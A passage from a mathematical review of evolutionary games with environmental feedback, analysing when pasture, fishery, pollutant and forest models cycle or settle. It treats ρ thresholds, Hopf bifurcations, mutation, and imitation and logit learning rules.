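The rest follows from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, under which a path confined to a region of the plane with finitely many rest points must approach a rest point, a closed loop, or a set of rest points joined by paths. When ρ is above 1, the equilibrium repels interior paths, they can't settle at a corner, and there are no closed loops, so they must approach the edge of the square, where paths join the corners. When ρ is below 1, the edge repels, and every path that starts inside the square converges to the equilibrium. Weitz and colleagues call the case above 1 an "oscillating tragedy of the commons", in which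 the swings come ever closer to complete depletion and complete recovery.

Other models do have a limit cycle. Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, study three species that each outcompete one of the others, in a circle. They follow a path past the three single-species states in the same way and find that the time spent near each grows by the ratio of attracting to repelling rates. Without seasons, and with one species growing half as fast as the other two, the coexistence point becomes unstable once the strength of competition passes 2.24, but the heteroclinic cycle starts to attract only at 2.38. Between these values both repel, and paths settle on a limit cycle that lies between the coexistence point and the heteroclinic cycle.

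In the pasture model, the equilibrium becomes unstable and the edge becomes attracting at the same value, ρ = 1, so there is no gap between the two thresholds. This result depends on the replicator equation. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (Liu, Cao and Wu, 2022) shows that the thresholds can differ if the probability of copying someone isn't proportional to the difference in payoffs.

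### A pasture that settles down

In their second example, Weitz and colleagues change three of the eight payoffs. P0 falls from 0.75 to 0.05, T1 rises from 4.5 to 7, and P1 rises from 1.25 to 2. The incentives become l0 = 0.95, f0 = 1.5, l1 = 3 and f1 = 1, so ρ = 1.5/2.85, or about 0.53.

The tie line now slopes down, from n = 0.49 on the left to n = 0.33 on the right. Between those values, each strategy does better when it is rare, so at each level of grass the herders settle on a single stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, with no second stable state to jump to. As the grass thickens from 0.33 to 0.49, the share of cooperators in that mixture falls from 100% to zero. If more than a third of the herders cooperate, the grass improves, which brings the share back down towards a third.

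The pasture ends up with a third of the herders cooperating and n at about 0.40. With ε = 0.1, the system overshoots this equilibrium, but each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before. If ε were below about 0.006, the system would approach the equilibrium without overshooting.

The three changes have very different effects when made one at a time to the first example:

| Payoff changed | ρ | Grass at equilibrium |
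|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.67 (unstable) |
| P0 lowered to 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.77 (stable) |
| T1 raised to 7 | 0.5 | 0.36 (stable) |
| P1 raised to 2 | 12 | 0.44 (unstable) |

Lowering P0 makes herders worse off when they all overgraze bare ground, which increases the gain from being the first to stop. This ends the growing swings and leaves the pasture in better condition. Raising T1, which makes the first herder to overgraze a rich pasture better off, also ends the swings, but leaves much less grass.

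The share of cooperators is a third in every row because the amount of grass stays constant only when x = 1/(1+θ). As long as the equilibrium stays inside the square, changing the payoffs changes the equilibrium amount of grass but not the share of cooperators.

### When restraint doesn't always pay on bare ground

So far, cooperation has earned more on a ruined pasture whatever the others did. Weitz and colleagues also consider the other possibilities, while keeping defection the better choice on full grass. The signs of l0 and f0 give four possible games on bare ground:

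| Game on bare ground | l0 | f0 | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation always earns more | positive | positive | steady mixture if ρ < 1, neutral orbits if ρ = 1, widening swings if ρ > 1 |
| Snowdrift game | positive | negative | steady mixture, on bare ground or on partly recovered grass |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | everyone defects on bare ground |
| Prisoner's dilemma | negative | negative | everyone defects on bare ground |

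In the prisoner's dilemma, which Hardin's herders face, defection earns more than cooperation no matter how much grass there is, so the cooperators disappear and then the grass does too.

The stag hunt is a game in which it is best to do what most others do. Suppose this is the game herders face on bare ground, and a pasture starts with poor grass and many cooperators. Cooperation spreads, the grass recovers, and defection then takes over and strips the ground again. This is almost a full circuit, but the path then stays in the bottom left corner, because the first herder to show restraint there would lose by it. In the simulations, every path that didn't start at a rest point or on an edge of the square ended in that corner, so a single boom and bust is weak evidence of a cycle.

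In the snowdrift game, some cooperators survive even on bare ground, where their share of the population settles at l0/(l0 − f0). The grass recovers if there are enough cooperators to outweigh the damage defectors do.

The share of herders who cooperate on bare ground can be high and still be too low for the grass to recover. In one example, R0 = 5, S0 = 4, T0 = 6 and P0 = 1, so l0 = 3 and f0 = −1, and 75% of the herders cooperate on bare ground. But θ is only 0.2, so it takes five cooperators to repair what one defector damages. The grass improves only if more than five in six herders (83%) cooperate, so the pasture remains bare.

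Raising S0 from 4 to 9 gives a lone cooperator on bare ground a much larger reward. If the ground stayed bare, 89% of the herders would now cooperate, which is enough for the grass to grow. As the grass grows, defection becomes more tempting, and the pasture settles with 83% cooperating and n at about 0.21 (using the example's replete payoffs, R1 = 3, S1 = 0, T1 = 5 and P1 = 1). Weitz and colleagues call it counterintuitive that cooperation is lower than the 89% expected on bare ground in the same game, but it is still higher than the 75% in the example with S0 = 4.

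The threshold is at S0 = 6. A higher reward below this value raises the share of cooperators but leaves no lasting grass. Once the reward passes the threshold, the share stays at five in six and further increases improve the grass instead.

A pasture with l0 > 0 can pass through all of the outcomes as f0 changes. The running example has l0 = 1, l1 = 2, f1 = 1, θ = 2 and f0 = 2. If only f0 changes, the ground stays bare when f0 is below −2, with a few cooperators on it. Between −2 and 2, the pasture settles with some grass. At exactly 2 it has neutral orbits, and above 2 it has widening swings. So the grass never recovers if the incentive to join the environmental movement is too weak, and it keeps collapsing and recovering if the incentive is too strong.

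As long as defection is the better choice on full grass, the pasture can escape permanent depletion only if l0 is positive.

### When overuse doesn't always pay on full grass

Defection might not be the better choice for everyone even when the resource is plentiful. Ito and Yamamichi (2024), in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, give the example of bacteria that make an enzyme in a patchy environment. If the producers keep some of the benefit, they can do better than non-producers while they are rare, even where enzyme is plentiful overall. Ito and Yamamichi add that some people would not fish voraciously however many fish there were.

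Ito and Yamamichi therefore allow any of the four games in the depleted state and any of the four in the replete state, which makes sixteen combinations. They also track which game the players are in at each level of the resource, because blending two games can produce a third. In the first worked example above, the herders are in a stag hunt while n is between 1/2 and 3/4, although the game is not a stag hunt in either the depleted or the replete state. In the second example, they pass through a snowdrift game. The tie line tilts one way in the first example and the other way in the second. When ρ = 1, the advantage switches at the same level of grass for every mixture of herders, so there is no third game.

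Ito and Yamamichi mainly add that the final state can depend on the starting point. When defection is the dominant strategy in plenty, the long-run outcome is the same from any starting point inside the square, apart from the size of a neutral orbit. With other payoffs in plenty, they find nine patterns in which the same pasture can end up in two different conditions. In the simplest, overgrazing always earns more on bare ground and restraint always earns more on full grass, the reverse of the usual incentives. Depending on where it starts, the pasture ends up either with full grass and no defectors or bare with no cooperators.

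The paper's most varied example combines a stag hunt on bare ground with a snowdrift game on full grass. On bare ground the payoffs are R0 = 8, S0 = 1, T0 = 7 and P0 = 4, so cooperation spreads only if more than 75% of the herders already cooperate. On full grass the payoffs are R1 = 5, S1 = 4, T1 = 6 and P1 = 1, and the herders settle at 75% cooperators.

If θ = 2, a third of the herders can hold the grass steady, so the 75% are more than enough to keep a full pasture full. A bare pasture where everyone defects is also stable, and which of the two the system reaches depends on where it starts. Here θ affects the kind of outcome, which it never did when all four incentives were positive.

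If θ = 0.2, keeping the grass steady takes 83% cooperators, so the full pasture deteriorates. What happens next depends on the payoffs:

| Payoffs, with θ = 0.2 | f0·f1 | l0·l1 | From a start with enough cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −3 | −3 | neutral orbits around x = 0.83, n = 0.5 |
| R0 raised to 10 | −9 | −3 | inward spiral to x = 0.83, n = 0.86 |
| T1 raised to 10 | −3 | −15 | outward spiral, then permanent collapse |

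The pasture also collapses in the first two cases if there are too few cooperators at the start. The spirals still wind outward when f0·f1 is larger than l0·l1, but the ratio ρ would be misleading here. In the second row, ρ would be 3, which means growing swings when the incentives are positive, but both products are negative there and the swings shrink.

The first row shows that a lasting cycle doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma when the resource is plentiful. Ito and Yamamichi find another set of neutral orbits when the two games change places, with the snowdrift game on bare ground and the stag hunt on full grass. These cycles are as fragile as those in the original model, because they require f0·f1 to equal l0·l1 exactly. In the first row, raising T1 from 6 to 6.1 turns the orbits into an outward spiral.

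## Resources that renew or decay on their own, and the speed of their response

The grass in the models so far changes only because of what the herders do. If it also grows on its own, the long-run outcome depends on how fast the grass responds, which made no difference before. With the right payoffs, the system enters a limit cycle if the resource responds slowly and settles down if it responds quickly. Tilman and colleagues worked this out for resources that grow back, such as fish, and for pollutants that break down. They also fitted competition between grasses and legumes, and a model of human decision-making, into the same framework.

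### Two kinds of resource, nearly the same equation

Take a fish stock of size m. Without fishing it grows along an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards the carrying capacity k, the most the water can support. Cooperators fish with low effort eL and defectors with high effort eH, so

dm/dt = rm(1 − m/k) − qm[eL·x + eH(1−x)]

where r is the growth rate and q is the fraction of the stock that a unit of effort removes per unit of time. If x stayed fixed, growth and catch would balance at a stock of

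M(x) = k − (kq/r)[eL·x + eH(1−x)]

The level at which the fish stock settles rises in a straight line from M(0), when everyone fishes hard, to M(1), when everyone fishes lightly. The variable n gives the stock's position between those two levels. A value of n = 0 now means a small stock rather than an empty sea, because Tilman and colleagues assume that some fish survive even when everyone fishes hard.

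The growth equation can be rewritten as dm/dt = (r/k)·m·[M(x) − m]. On the new scale the stock M(x) sits at n = x, so in strategy time

dn/dt = ε(rm/k)(x − n)

A pollutant works in a similar way. It breaks down at rate α, while cooperators emit it at a low rate eL and defectors at a high rate eH:

dm/dt = −αm + eL·x + eH(1−x)

With x fixed, the concentration settles between eL/α and eH/α. Defining n = (eH − αm)/(eH − eL) makes n = 1 the cleanest of these states and n = 0 the dirtiest, and the equation becomes

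dn/dt = εα(x − n)

In both cases n follows x. The pollutant always responds at the same rate, while the fish stock responds at a rate proportional to its size, so a heavily fished stock responds slowly. The possible outcomes are the same for both, and *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021) uses only the decaying version because it has fewer parameters.

The restoration ratio θ no longer appears, so it doesn't determine the equilibrium share of cooperators. The equilibrium is now where the tie line crosses the diagonal n = x, so a change in payoffs shifts the share of cooperators and the state of the resource together.

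### Where the damping comes from

The damping works as it did for Brown and Taddei's decaying good. If a wet summer raises n 0.1 above equilibrium, x − n becomes −0.1, and the grass starts to fall back even if nobody changes their behavior.

With u and v once more standing for small deviations in x and n, the pollutant version gives

du/dt = au − bv

dv/dt = εα(u − v)

where

a = x\*(1−x\*)[(f0 − l0)(1−x\*) + (f1 − l1)x\*]

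b = x\*(1−x\*)[(l0 + f1)(1−x\*) + (l1 + f0)x\*]

The new term is −εαv. It changes the trace of the Jacobian (the sum of its two eigenvalues) from a to a − εα. The determinant (the product of the eigenvalues) is εα(b − a), which is positive whenever both incentives to lead are positive. The equilibrium is therefore stable if a is less than εα and unstable if a is greater.

As before, a is positive only if following outweighs leading. But now that isn't enough, because a also has to exceed the resource's own damping. If the incentives to lead, l0 and l1, are both positive, a limit cycle requires all of the following:

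- f0 and f1 are both positive
- the follow-to-lead ratio ρ is greater than 1
- ε is less than a/α

The condition on f0 and f1 is needed because ρ could also exceed 1 if both incentives to follow were negative and their product were large enough. In that case, a would be negative and the equilibrium would be stable at any speed.

For fish, rm\*/k replaces α, where m\* is the equilibrium stock and k is the carrying capacity. If the equilibrium stock is half the carrying capacity, it responds at rate r/2, and the threshold for ε is twice as high as for a pollutant with α = r.

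The threshold also depends on the size of the payoffs. Doubling all four incentives leaves the equilibrium and ρ unchanged but doubles a, because strategies spread at a rate proportional to payoff differences. A resource can therefore be "slow" simply because the payoffs are large.

### A worked example

In one of their simulations, Tilman and colleagues use l0 = 1, f0 = 3, l1 = 2, f1 = 1 and α = 1, which makes ρ = 1.5. The cooperators' advantage is then

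πC − πD = 1 + 2x − 2n − 3xn

At equilibrium n = x, so this becomes 1 − 3x² = 0, and x\* = n\* = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The bracketed term in *a* is 2(1−x\*) − x\*, which is about 0.268, and x\*(1−x\*) is about 0.244. Their product gives a threshold of ε ≈ 0.065.

At the threshold b is 0.911, and the determinant is 0.0654 × (0.911 − 0.065), or about 0.055. Its square root is 0.235 radians per unit of time, so one circuit takes 2π/0.235, or about 27 time units. The behaviour of small swings at three speeds is:

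| Relative speed ε | Time for one small circuit | Size after one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 35% of the original |
| 0.065 (threshold) | 27 | unchanged |
| 0.03 | 40 | about double |

With the same payoffs in the Weitz environment, the swings would keep widening forever at any speed. Here they level off, and the case of a very slow resource shows why.

The tie line runs from n = 0.5 on the left to n = 0.6 on the right. Users switch late, as in the earlier example. While nearly everyone cooperates, defectors grow at the rate 5n − 3 and n rises at the rate ε(1−n), so defectors return to their starting share when 5n + 2 ln(1−n) returns to its starting value. While nearly everyone defects, the same is true of cooperators and 2n − ln n. If users switch to cooperation at n = 0.5, the next four switches come at 0.69, 0.35, 0.78 and 0.30, and the cycle then settles between about 0.81 and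 0.28.

In the Weitz example, each switch came later than the one before because nearly full grass took a long time to begin declining. A resource with its own dynamics starts to fall at once, at a rate of about ε, when everyone is defecting and n is close to 1.

The model is still hard to believe for real users when the resource responds very slowly. At ε = 0.01, the cycle takes about 235 time units, and defectors fall to roughly one in 10¹⁸ before they recover. The limit cycle has a fixed size, but it can bring defectors so close to zero that a finite population could not complete it. The cycle is more plausible when ε is only slightly below the threshold.

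### What is proved and what rests on simulation

The equilibrium loses stability at the threshold through a Hopf bifurcation. The Jacobian is enough to establish this, but not whether a small stable cycle appears as ε falls below the threshold or a small unstable one disappears there. That depends on the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, in the *Supplementary Information* to their paper, describe the bifurcation as supercritical, the stable kind, which requires a negative coefficient. Consistent with this, the coefficient is negative in the worked example. Just below the threshold, at ε = 0.064, n varies by about 0.05 on either side of its equilibrium value and x by about 0.17.

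Below the threshold, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that a cycle exists if both incentives to lead are positive. Paths can't leave the square, and the interior equilibrium repels them. The only other rest points are the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a path can end at one of these only if it starts with a single strategy present, so the remaining possibility is a closed loop. The theorem doesn't establish how many loops there are. The claim that there is just one, and that it attracts every path, comes from simulations.

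Above the threshold the proof has a gap. Multiplying the flow by 1/[x(1−x)], in the same way that Gong and colleagues rescaled the Weitz equations, makes it contract wherever

(f0 − l0)(1−n) + (f1 − l1)n < εα/[x(1−x)]

If neither incentive to follow exceeds the matching incentive to lead, this condition holds throughout the interior of the square and there are no cycles at any speed. Otherwise, it certainly holds if εα is above a quarter of the larger of f0 − l0 and f1 − l1, because x(1−x) is never more than 1/4. In the worked example, this bound rules out cycles for ε above 0.5.

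Between 0.065 and 0.5 the equilibrium is stable, but a stable limit cycle could in principle surround it, with an unstable cycle between the two. Some starting points would then lead to permanent cycles and others to the equilibrium. Tilman and colleagues ran extensive simulations and found no such cases for ρ below 1. In their general account, every path reaches the equilibrium when it is stable and both incentives to lead are positive. For harvested stocks, the argument that rules out cycles requires an extra condition on the two levels of effort.

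### Cycles next to a stable state

When l0 and l1 are both negative, nobody gains from being first to change. The system then ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on where it starts. The only interior equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts paths from two opposite directions and repels them in the others. A closed path in the plane can't surround only a saddle, so cycles are impossible.

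In the more surprising case, one incentive to lead is negative. Tilman and colleagues simulate l0 = 2, f0 = 1, l1 = −1/8 and f1 = 4, again with α = 1. The first person to overuse a rich resource now loses slightly, so full cooperation on a rich resource is stable. But overuse brings a large gain once others are doing it. There are also two interior equilibria, at x = n = 0.41 and x = n = 0.96, and the upper one is a saddle.

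If ε is above about 0.26, the lower equilibrium is stable too, and the system ends either there or at full cooperation, depending on where it starts. If the resource responds somewhat more slowly, the lower equilibrium becomes unstable and a limit cycle forms around it. Some starting points then lead to endless cycles, and others to a rich resource that nobody overuses.

If the resource is slower still, the cycle disappears and every simulated path ends at full cooperation. Defection earns more than cooperation only when there are enough other defectors. With 10% defectors, it earns more once n passes 0.79, but with no defectors it earns less even at n = 1. A slow resource gives cooperation time to spread almost completely while n is still low. By the time the resource is rich, too few defectors are left for defection to earn more.

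Swapping cooperation with defection and rich with poor leaves the pollutant model unchanged. So if the negative incentive is l0 instead of l1, there are also cycles at intermediate speeds, but a very slow resource ends up poor, with everyone defecting. Whether slowness helps or harms the resource depends on which change of behaviour individuals have no incentive to lead.

When defection is the better choice on full grass, a pasture in the Weitz environment can escape permanent depletion only if l0 is positive. A resource that grows on its own can escape through these cycles even when l0 is negative, if enough people cooperate at the start.

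### Why ordinary fishing doesn't cycle

Tilman and colleagues found that in the simplest model of a fishery, any cycles die out. In such a cycle, boats overfish, the stock collapses, some crews cut back, the fish return, and the crews go back to fishing hard.

A boat that applies effort e to a stock m earns pqme − we, where p is the price of fish and w is the cost of a unit of effort. Light fishing therefore has an advantage over hard fishing of

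πC − πD = (eH − eL)(w − pqm)

This contains the stock but not x, so l0 = f0, l1 = f1 and ρ = 1. In the Weitz environment, ρ = 1 would give neutral orbits. With a logistic stock, a is zero and the trace is negative, so the swings shrink for every value of ε.

In the earlier fishery example, a unit of effort costs 4 and would bring in 10 from a full stock. Suppose the stock would settle at 70% of capacity if every boat fished lightly and at 20% if every boat fished hard. The incentive to fish lightly on the poor stock is then proportional to 4 − 2 = 2, and the incentive to fish hard on the rich stock is proportional to 7 − 4 = 3. The fishery does not cycle but settles with 40% of boats fishing lightly and the stock at 40% of capacity. Revenue then equals costs, so no boat makes a profit and the tragedy of the commons remains.

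If hard fishing stays profitable even when everyone does it, every boat ends up fishing hard. Boats that would lose money even if they all fished lightly still end up fishing lightly, because that loses the least.

Tilman and colleagues found no cycles when they let the price fall linearly as the total catch rises, although changing prices do cause cycles in some farm markets. Some cases had one stable state and others had two. When more boats fish lightly, the catch is smaller and the price goes up, which makes hard fishing more attractive. The price change therefore makes whichever strategy is spreading less attractive, and a becomes negative.

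The rescaling method turns this into a proof for both pricing rules. Multiplying the flow by 1/[x(1−x)m] gives a rate of expansion of

(1/m)·∂(πC − πD)/∂x − εr/[kx(1−x)]

The first term is zero with a fixed price and negative with a market price, and the second is always negative. The rescaled flow contracts everywhere, so it has no closed loops at any speed.

Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, using a different model of harvesting. In their model, the amount each person takes depends on the strategy of the person they meet, but the spread of cooperation depends only on the resource, apart from the usual factor x(1−x). In an infinite population, the equilibrium is stable and there are no closed loops.

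### Fishing where the others fish

A fishery can cycle if a technique becomes more productive as more boats use it. Crews that fish lightly might tell each other where the fish are, for example, or a common technique might make skilled labour easier to find. Tilman and colleagues represent this by making q depend on x:

qL = q0(1 + gL·x)

qH = q0[1 + gH(1−x)]

where gL and gH are the largest gains available to light and hard fishing. This raises the incentives to follow.

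The gains need not be large. In the simulated example, light fishing becomes up to 22% more productive and hard fishing up to 5%. The other parameters are r = 0.33, k = 4, q0 = 0.5, eL = 0.33, eH = 0.6, p = 10 and w = 5. At equilibrium, about 57% of boats fish lightly and the stock is at 28% of capacity. This equilibrium is unstable when ε is below about 1.5, and Tilman and colleagues got a stable limit cycle when they ran the model at ε = 1.3.

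Faster fish growth has a less predictable effect here. In another example with ε = 2.1, the fishery is barely stable at r = 0.29, cycles at r = 0.34 and is stable again at r = 0.41. Faster growth speeds up the stock's response, but it also shifts the equilibrium from mostly light fishing to mostly hard fishing. Strategies change fastest when both are common, so cycles arise most easily between these extremes.

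Social pressure can have the same effect as a productive technique. Tilman and colleagues reanalyse a model by Sigdel, Anand and Bauch (2017) in which people form opinions about conserving a forest and feel pressure to agree with the majority. Suppose the value of conservation is 0.75 and a population with no conservationists would leave half the forest standing. With pressure of strength ξ, both incentives to lead are 0.25 − ξ and both incentives to follow are 0.25 + ξ.

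Without pressure to conform, ρ = 1 and there are no cycles. At ξ = 0.1, ρ is 5.4, and the forest can cycle if social learning is more than 15 times as fast as the forest's regeneration. At ξ = 0.2, this threshold falls to 7.5 times. Once ξ passes 0.25, both incentives to lead are negative and the cycles disappear. Everyone then ends up either conserving the forest or clearing it, depending on the starting point.

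### Tipping points and the Weitz result

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2020) presents the finding that speed matters in the Tilman model as contrary to the Weitz result that speed makes no difference. Ito and Yamamichi later confirmed the Weitz result numerically. Both results are correct, and Tilman and colleagues connect them with a model that includes the Weitz environment as a special case.

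Imagine a pasture made up of many small patches. Each patch has a tipping point, a share of cooperators above which it improves and below which it deteriorates. If the tipping points are spread evenly over a range of width s around a central value μ, then

dn/dt = εn(1−n)[x − μ − s(n − 1/2)]

Here n is the fraction of the patches in good condition. Patches that tolerate many defectors recover first, and the remaining ones need more and more cooperators. Further improvement therefore gets harder as n rises, which has the same damping effect as natural growth or decay. If s = 0, all the patches tip at the same value of x, and the equation becomes the Weitz equation with μ = 1/(1+θ). (The ε here is 1+θ times the earlier one.)

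The lower right entry of the Jacobian is −εn\*(1−n\*)s, so the equilibrium is unstable when

ε < a/[n\*(1−n\*)s]

where a is again the upper left entry. As s shrinks, the threshold goes to infinity, until any speed counts as slow. In the Weitz environment the entry is exactly zero, and speed drops out of the condition altogether. That remains true in Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, where random changes in access to the resource alter the payoffs. The fluctuations change a, but the zero stays where it was.

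The table uses the incentives from the worked example with μ = 1/2. The last column gives the factor by which the time spent near each corner grows (or shrinks, if below 1) on each circuit, calculated as in the Weitz model.

| Spread of tipping points, s | Equilibrium unstable for ε below | Growth factor near the edge of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
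| 0 (Weitz) | any value | 1.5 |

With s = 0.3 and a slow environment, both the equilibrium and the edge repel, so there must be a limit cycle between them. Simulations by Tilman and colleagues with this spread also cycle when ε = 0.5, but settle down when ε = 2.

A little variety among the patches is enough to make speed matter to the equilibrium, but replacing the heteroclinic cycle with a limit cycle takes more variety. With these incentives, the edge keeps attracting nearby paths until the spread reaches about 0.1, whatever the environment's speed. At s = 0.05 and a high ε, a pasture that starts near the equilibrium settles down, while one that starts close enough to the edge goes through ever longer collapses and recoveries.

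### A resource that responds at once

If ε is extremely large, the resource adjusts before anyone changes strategy. In the growth and decay models, n is then always equal to x, and the worked example reduces to

dx/dt = x(1−x)(1 − 3x²)

The share of cooperators rises if it is below 0.577 and falls if it is above, without overshooting.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, build this assumption in from the start. The quality of their environment depends only on the current share of cooperators, and the depleted game is the replete game with its rows swapped, so

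dx/dt = x(1−x)(1−2x)[(P−S)(1−x) + (T−R)x]

where the payoffs are those of the replete game. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, every population that contains both strategies ends up half cooperators and half defectors. The same payoffs produced endless neutral orbits when the grass took time to respond.

Other payoffs make the outcome depend on the starting point. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 0, whichever strategy starts with more than half the population takes over. If T rises to 3.5, populations that start with more than half cooperators settle at two-thirds cooperators, and those that start with fewer end up with none. None of these populations can cycle, because the resource no longer varies independently and x is the only variable left.

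## How mutation, learning rules and delays create or remove cycles

Under the replicator equation, oscillations in the Weitz model can keep growing because a strategy that has almost vanished recovers slowly. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) lists no stable limit cycle among the model's long-run outcomes when defection is the better choice at full resource levels.

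Real users depart from the replicator equation, though. They experiment, they respond to large payoff gaps less than proportionally, and they act on old information. Each can produce a limit cycle, sometimes with payoffs that produce none under the replicator equation.

### A trickle of the rare strategy

Gong and colleagues added random switching to the Weitz model. Genes mutate, and people try things out for no particular reason. If individuals switch strategy at rate μ whatever the payoffs, defectors become cooperators at rate μ(1−x) and cooperators become defectors at rate μx, so

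dx/dt = x(1−x)(πC − πD) + μ(1−2x)

The resource equation stays the same. This is the replicator-mutator equation.

A small μ makes little difference when both strategies are common. It matters near the left and right edges of the square, where x(1−x) is almost zero but the new term isn't. Suppose nearly everyone defects on full grass. Selection shrinks the cooperators' share at the proportional rate f1, but mutation adds to it at about the rate μ, so the share can't fall below about μ/f1. In the earlier example of widening swings, f1 is 0.25, so a mutation rate of 0.001 would keep at least 0.4% of the herders cooperating. Without mutation, their share fell to about three in 10³³.

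Cooperators starting at 0.4% take over bare ground in roughly 20 time units, no matter how long the grass was full beforehand. A long stay near one corner therefore no longer causes a longer stay near the next. Gong and colleagues proved that any positive mutation rate makes the edge of the square repel nearby paths, as long as there is an interior equilibrium.

Mutation also damps small swings around that equilibrium, because a surplus of cooperators now loses more members to random switching than it gains. The calculation is simplest when θ = 1, so that half the herders cooperate at equilibrium. The coefficient a, which measures how strongly a surplus of cooperators reinforces itself, then becomes a − 2μ. The equilibrium is unstable if

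μ < (f0·f1 − l0·l1) / [4(f0 + l0 + l1 + f1)]

The right-hand side is positive only if ρ is above 1. Below this threshold, the equilibrium and the edge both repel, so a closed loop must lie between them. Gong and colleagues found that the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative, so the cycle that appears at the threshold is stable.

In one of their examples, f0 = 3, l0 = 0.2, l1 = 0.5 and f1 = 1, so the threshold for μ is 2.9/18.8, or about 0.154. Their simulation produces a small loop around x = 0.5 and n = 0.68 at μ = 0.1540, and a large loop close to the edge of the square at μ = 0.005. As μ approaches zero, the loop merges into the heteroclinic cycle around that edge.

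A rate of 0.154 is very high for genes; Gong and colleagues mention 1 in 400 per site as an extreme mutation rate for an organism. If one unit of time is about a generation, microbes with these payoffs would go through large cycles in which each strategy nearly disappears in turn. People who experiment often could have much milder cycles.

When ρ ≤ 1, mutation never creates a cycle. When ρ = 1, any mutation turns the neutral orbits into inward spirals. Mutation also pulls the share of cooperators towards one half. If θ < 1, that share is too small to maintain the grass, so more mutation means less grass at equilibrium, and enough mutation can eliminate the interior equilibrium.

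The proof that there is only one limit cycle applies only when θ = 1 and f0 + l1 = l0 + f1. In that case, almost every path converges to the cycle. For other values of θ, the number of limit cycles is an open question.

### Copying that levels off

The probability of copying someone can't exceed 1, so it can't keep rising in proportion to the payoff gap, as the replicator equation assumes. Liu and colleagues allow for this by writing

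dx/dt = x(1−x)[g(βΔ) − g(−βΔ)], where Δ = πC − πD

Here g is any smoothly increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and β measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. A common choice is the Fermi function, g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the square bracket into tanh(βΔ/2). This is nearly proportional to Δ when Δ is small and approaches 1 when Δ is large.

With fixed payoffs, the choice of g affects only how fast the population moves towards an outcome it would reach anyway. The choice matters more on the pasture because it changes how fast the herders change strategy relative to how fast the grass changes, by an amount that varies across the square.

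Near the interior equilibrium the payoff gap is close to zero and the response is practically linear. The equilibrium is therefore still stable if ρ is below 1 and unstable if ρ is above 1. At the corners, the gaps are the four incentives themselves. The time spent near each corner now grows on each circuit by a factor of

tanh(βf0/2)·tanh(βf1/2) / [tanh(βl0/2)·tanh(βl1/2)]

in place of ρ, so the edge can start to attract at a different point from the one at which the equilibrium loses stability.

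In the example that Liu and colleagues simulate, l0 = 2, f0 = 1, l1 = 3 and f1 = 8, so ρ is 8/6, or 1.33. Under the replicator equation the swings would widen forever, largely because cooperators on full grass die out quickly, at a rate of 8. With the Fermi function and β = 1, that rate can't exceed 1. The growth factor drops to 0.67, so the edge repels while the equilibrium remains unstable, and the simulated paths settle on a stable limit cycle. By the formula, this change happens at a β of about 0.31. If herders are less sensitive than that, they respond almost linearly over the whole range of payoffs, and the swings keep widening.

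The reverse happens if each incentive to lead is swapped with the matching incentive to follow. The equilibrium is then stable, but the growth factor is about 1.5 and the edge attracts too. An unstable limit cycle separates the starting points that lead to the equilibrium from those that lead to ever longer collapses. Liu and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations of such a case. A pasture like this would recover from a mild drought but might never settle down after a severe one, so its recovery from small shocks would be little evidence that it is safe from large ones.

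### More rational herders, and a worse pasture

Imitators need to see someone else doing better. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, studied herders who instead compare the payoffs of both strategies and usually pick the higher one, a rule known as logit learning:

dx/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) − x

The fraction is the probability that a herder who reconsiders chooses to cooperate. At β = 0, the herder is equally likely to choose either option. As β rises, the herder makes fewer mistakes, and in the limit always takes the better option. Unlike an imitator, a logit learner can take up a strategy nobody else is using.

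Paarporn chose payoffs for which imitation always ends with everyone defecting on bare ground: l0 = −0.5, f0 = 1.5, l1 = 0.5 and f1 = 0.25, with θ = 0.8. The first herder to show restraint on bare ground loses by it, and restraint pays only if more than a quarter of the herders practise it. The grass needs about 56% cooperators to hold steady. The outcome depends on β as follows:

| Rationality β | Long-run outcome |
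|---|---|
| Below 0.365 | bare ground |
| 0.365 to 5.68 | steady, partly grown grass |
| 5.68 to about 7.2 | stable limit cycle |
| About 7.2 to 7.84 | limit cycle or bare ground, depending on the start |
| Above 7.84 | bare ground |

At β = 0, half the herders cooperate, which is slightly too few to sustain the grass. On bare ground, cooperating gives the higher payoff when more than a quarter of herders cooperate, so even a weak response to payoffs raises the share above half. It reaches 56% at β = 0.365. From there to β = 2, the equilibrium level of the grass rises with β. It equals 0.61 − 0.22/β, which gives 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.50 at β = 2.

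The cycle comes from the self-reinforcement of a change in behaviour. If u is a small surplus of cooperators, its coefficient in the equation for du/dt is

βx\*(1−x\*)·∂Δ/∂x − 1

The −1 term provides constant damping, because herders keep reconsidering and drop choices that the payoffs don't support. The other term is positive here because following outweighs leading, and it grows with β. The two terms cancel at β = 5.68, where a Hopf bifurcation occurs. In Paarporn's simulations, the cycle is stable and widens as β increases.

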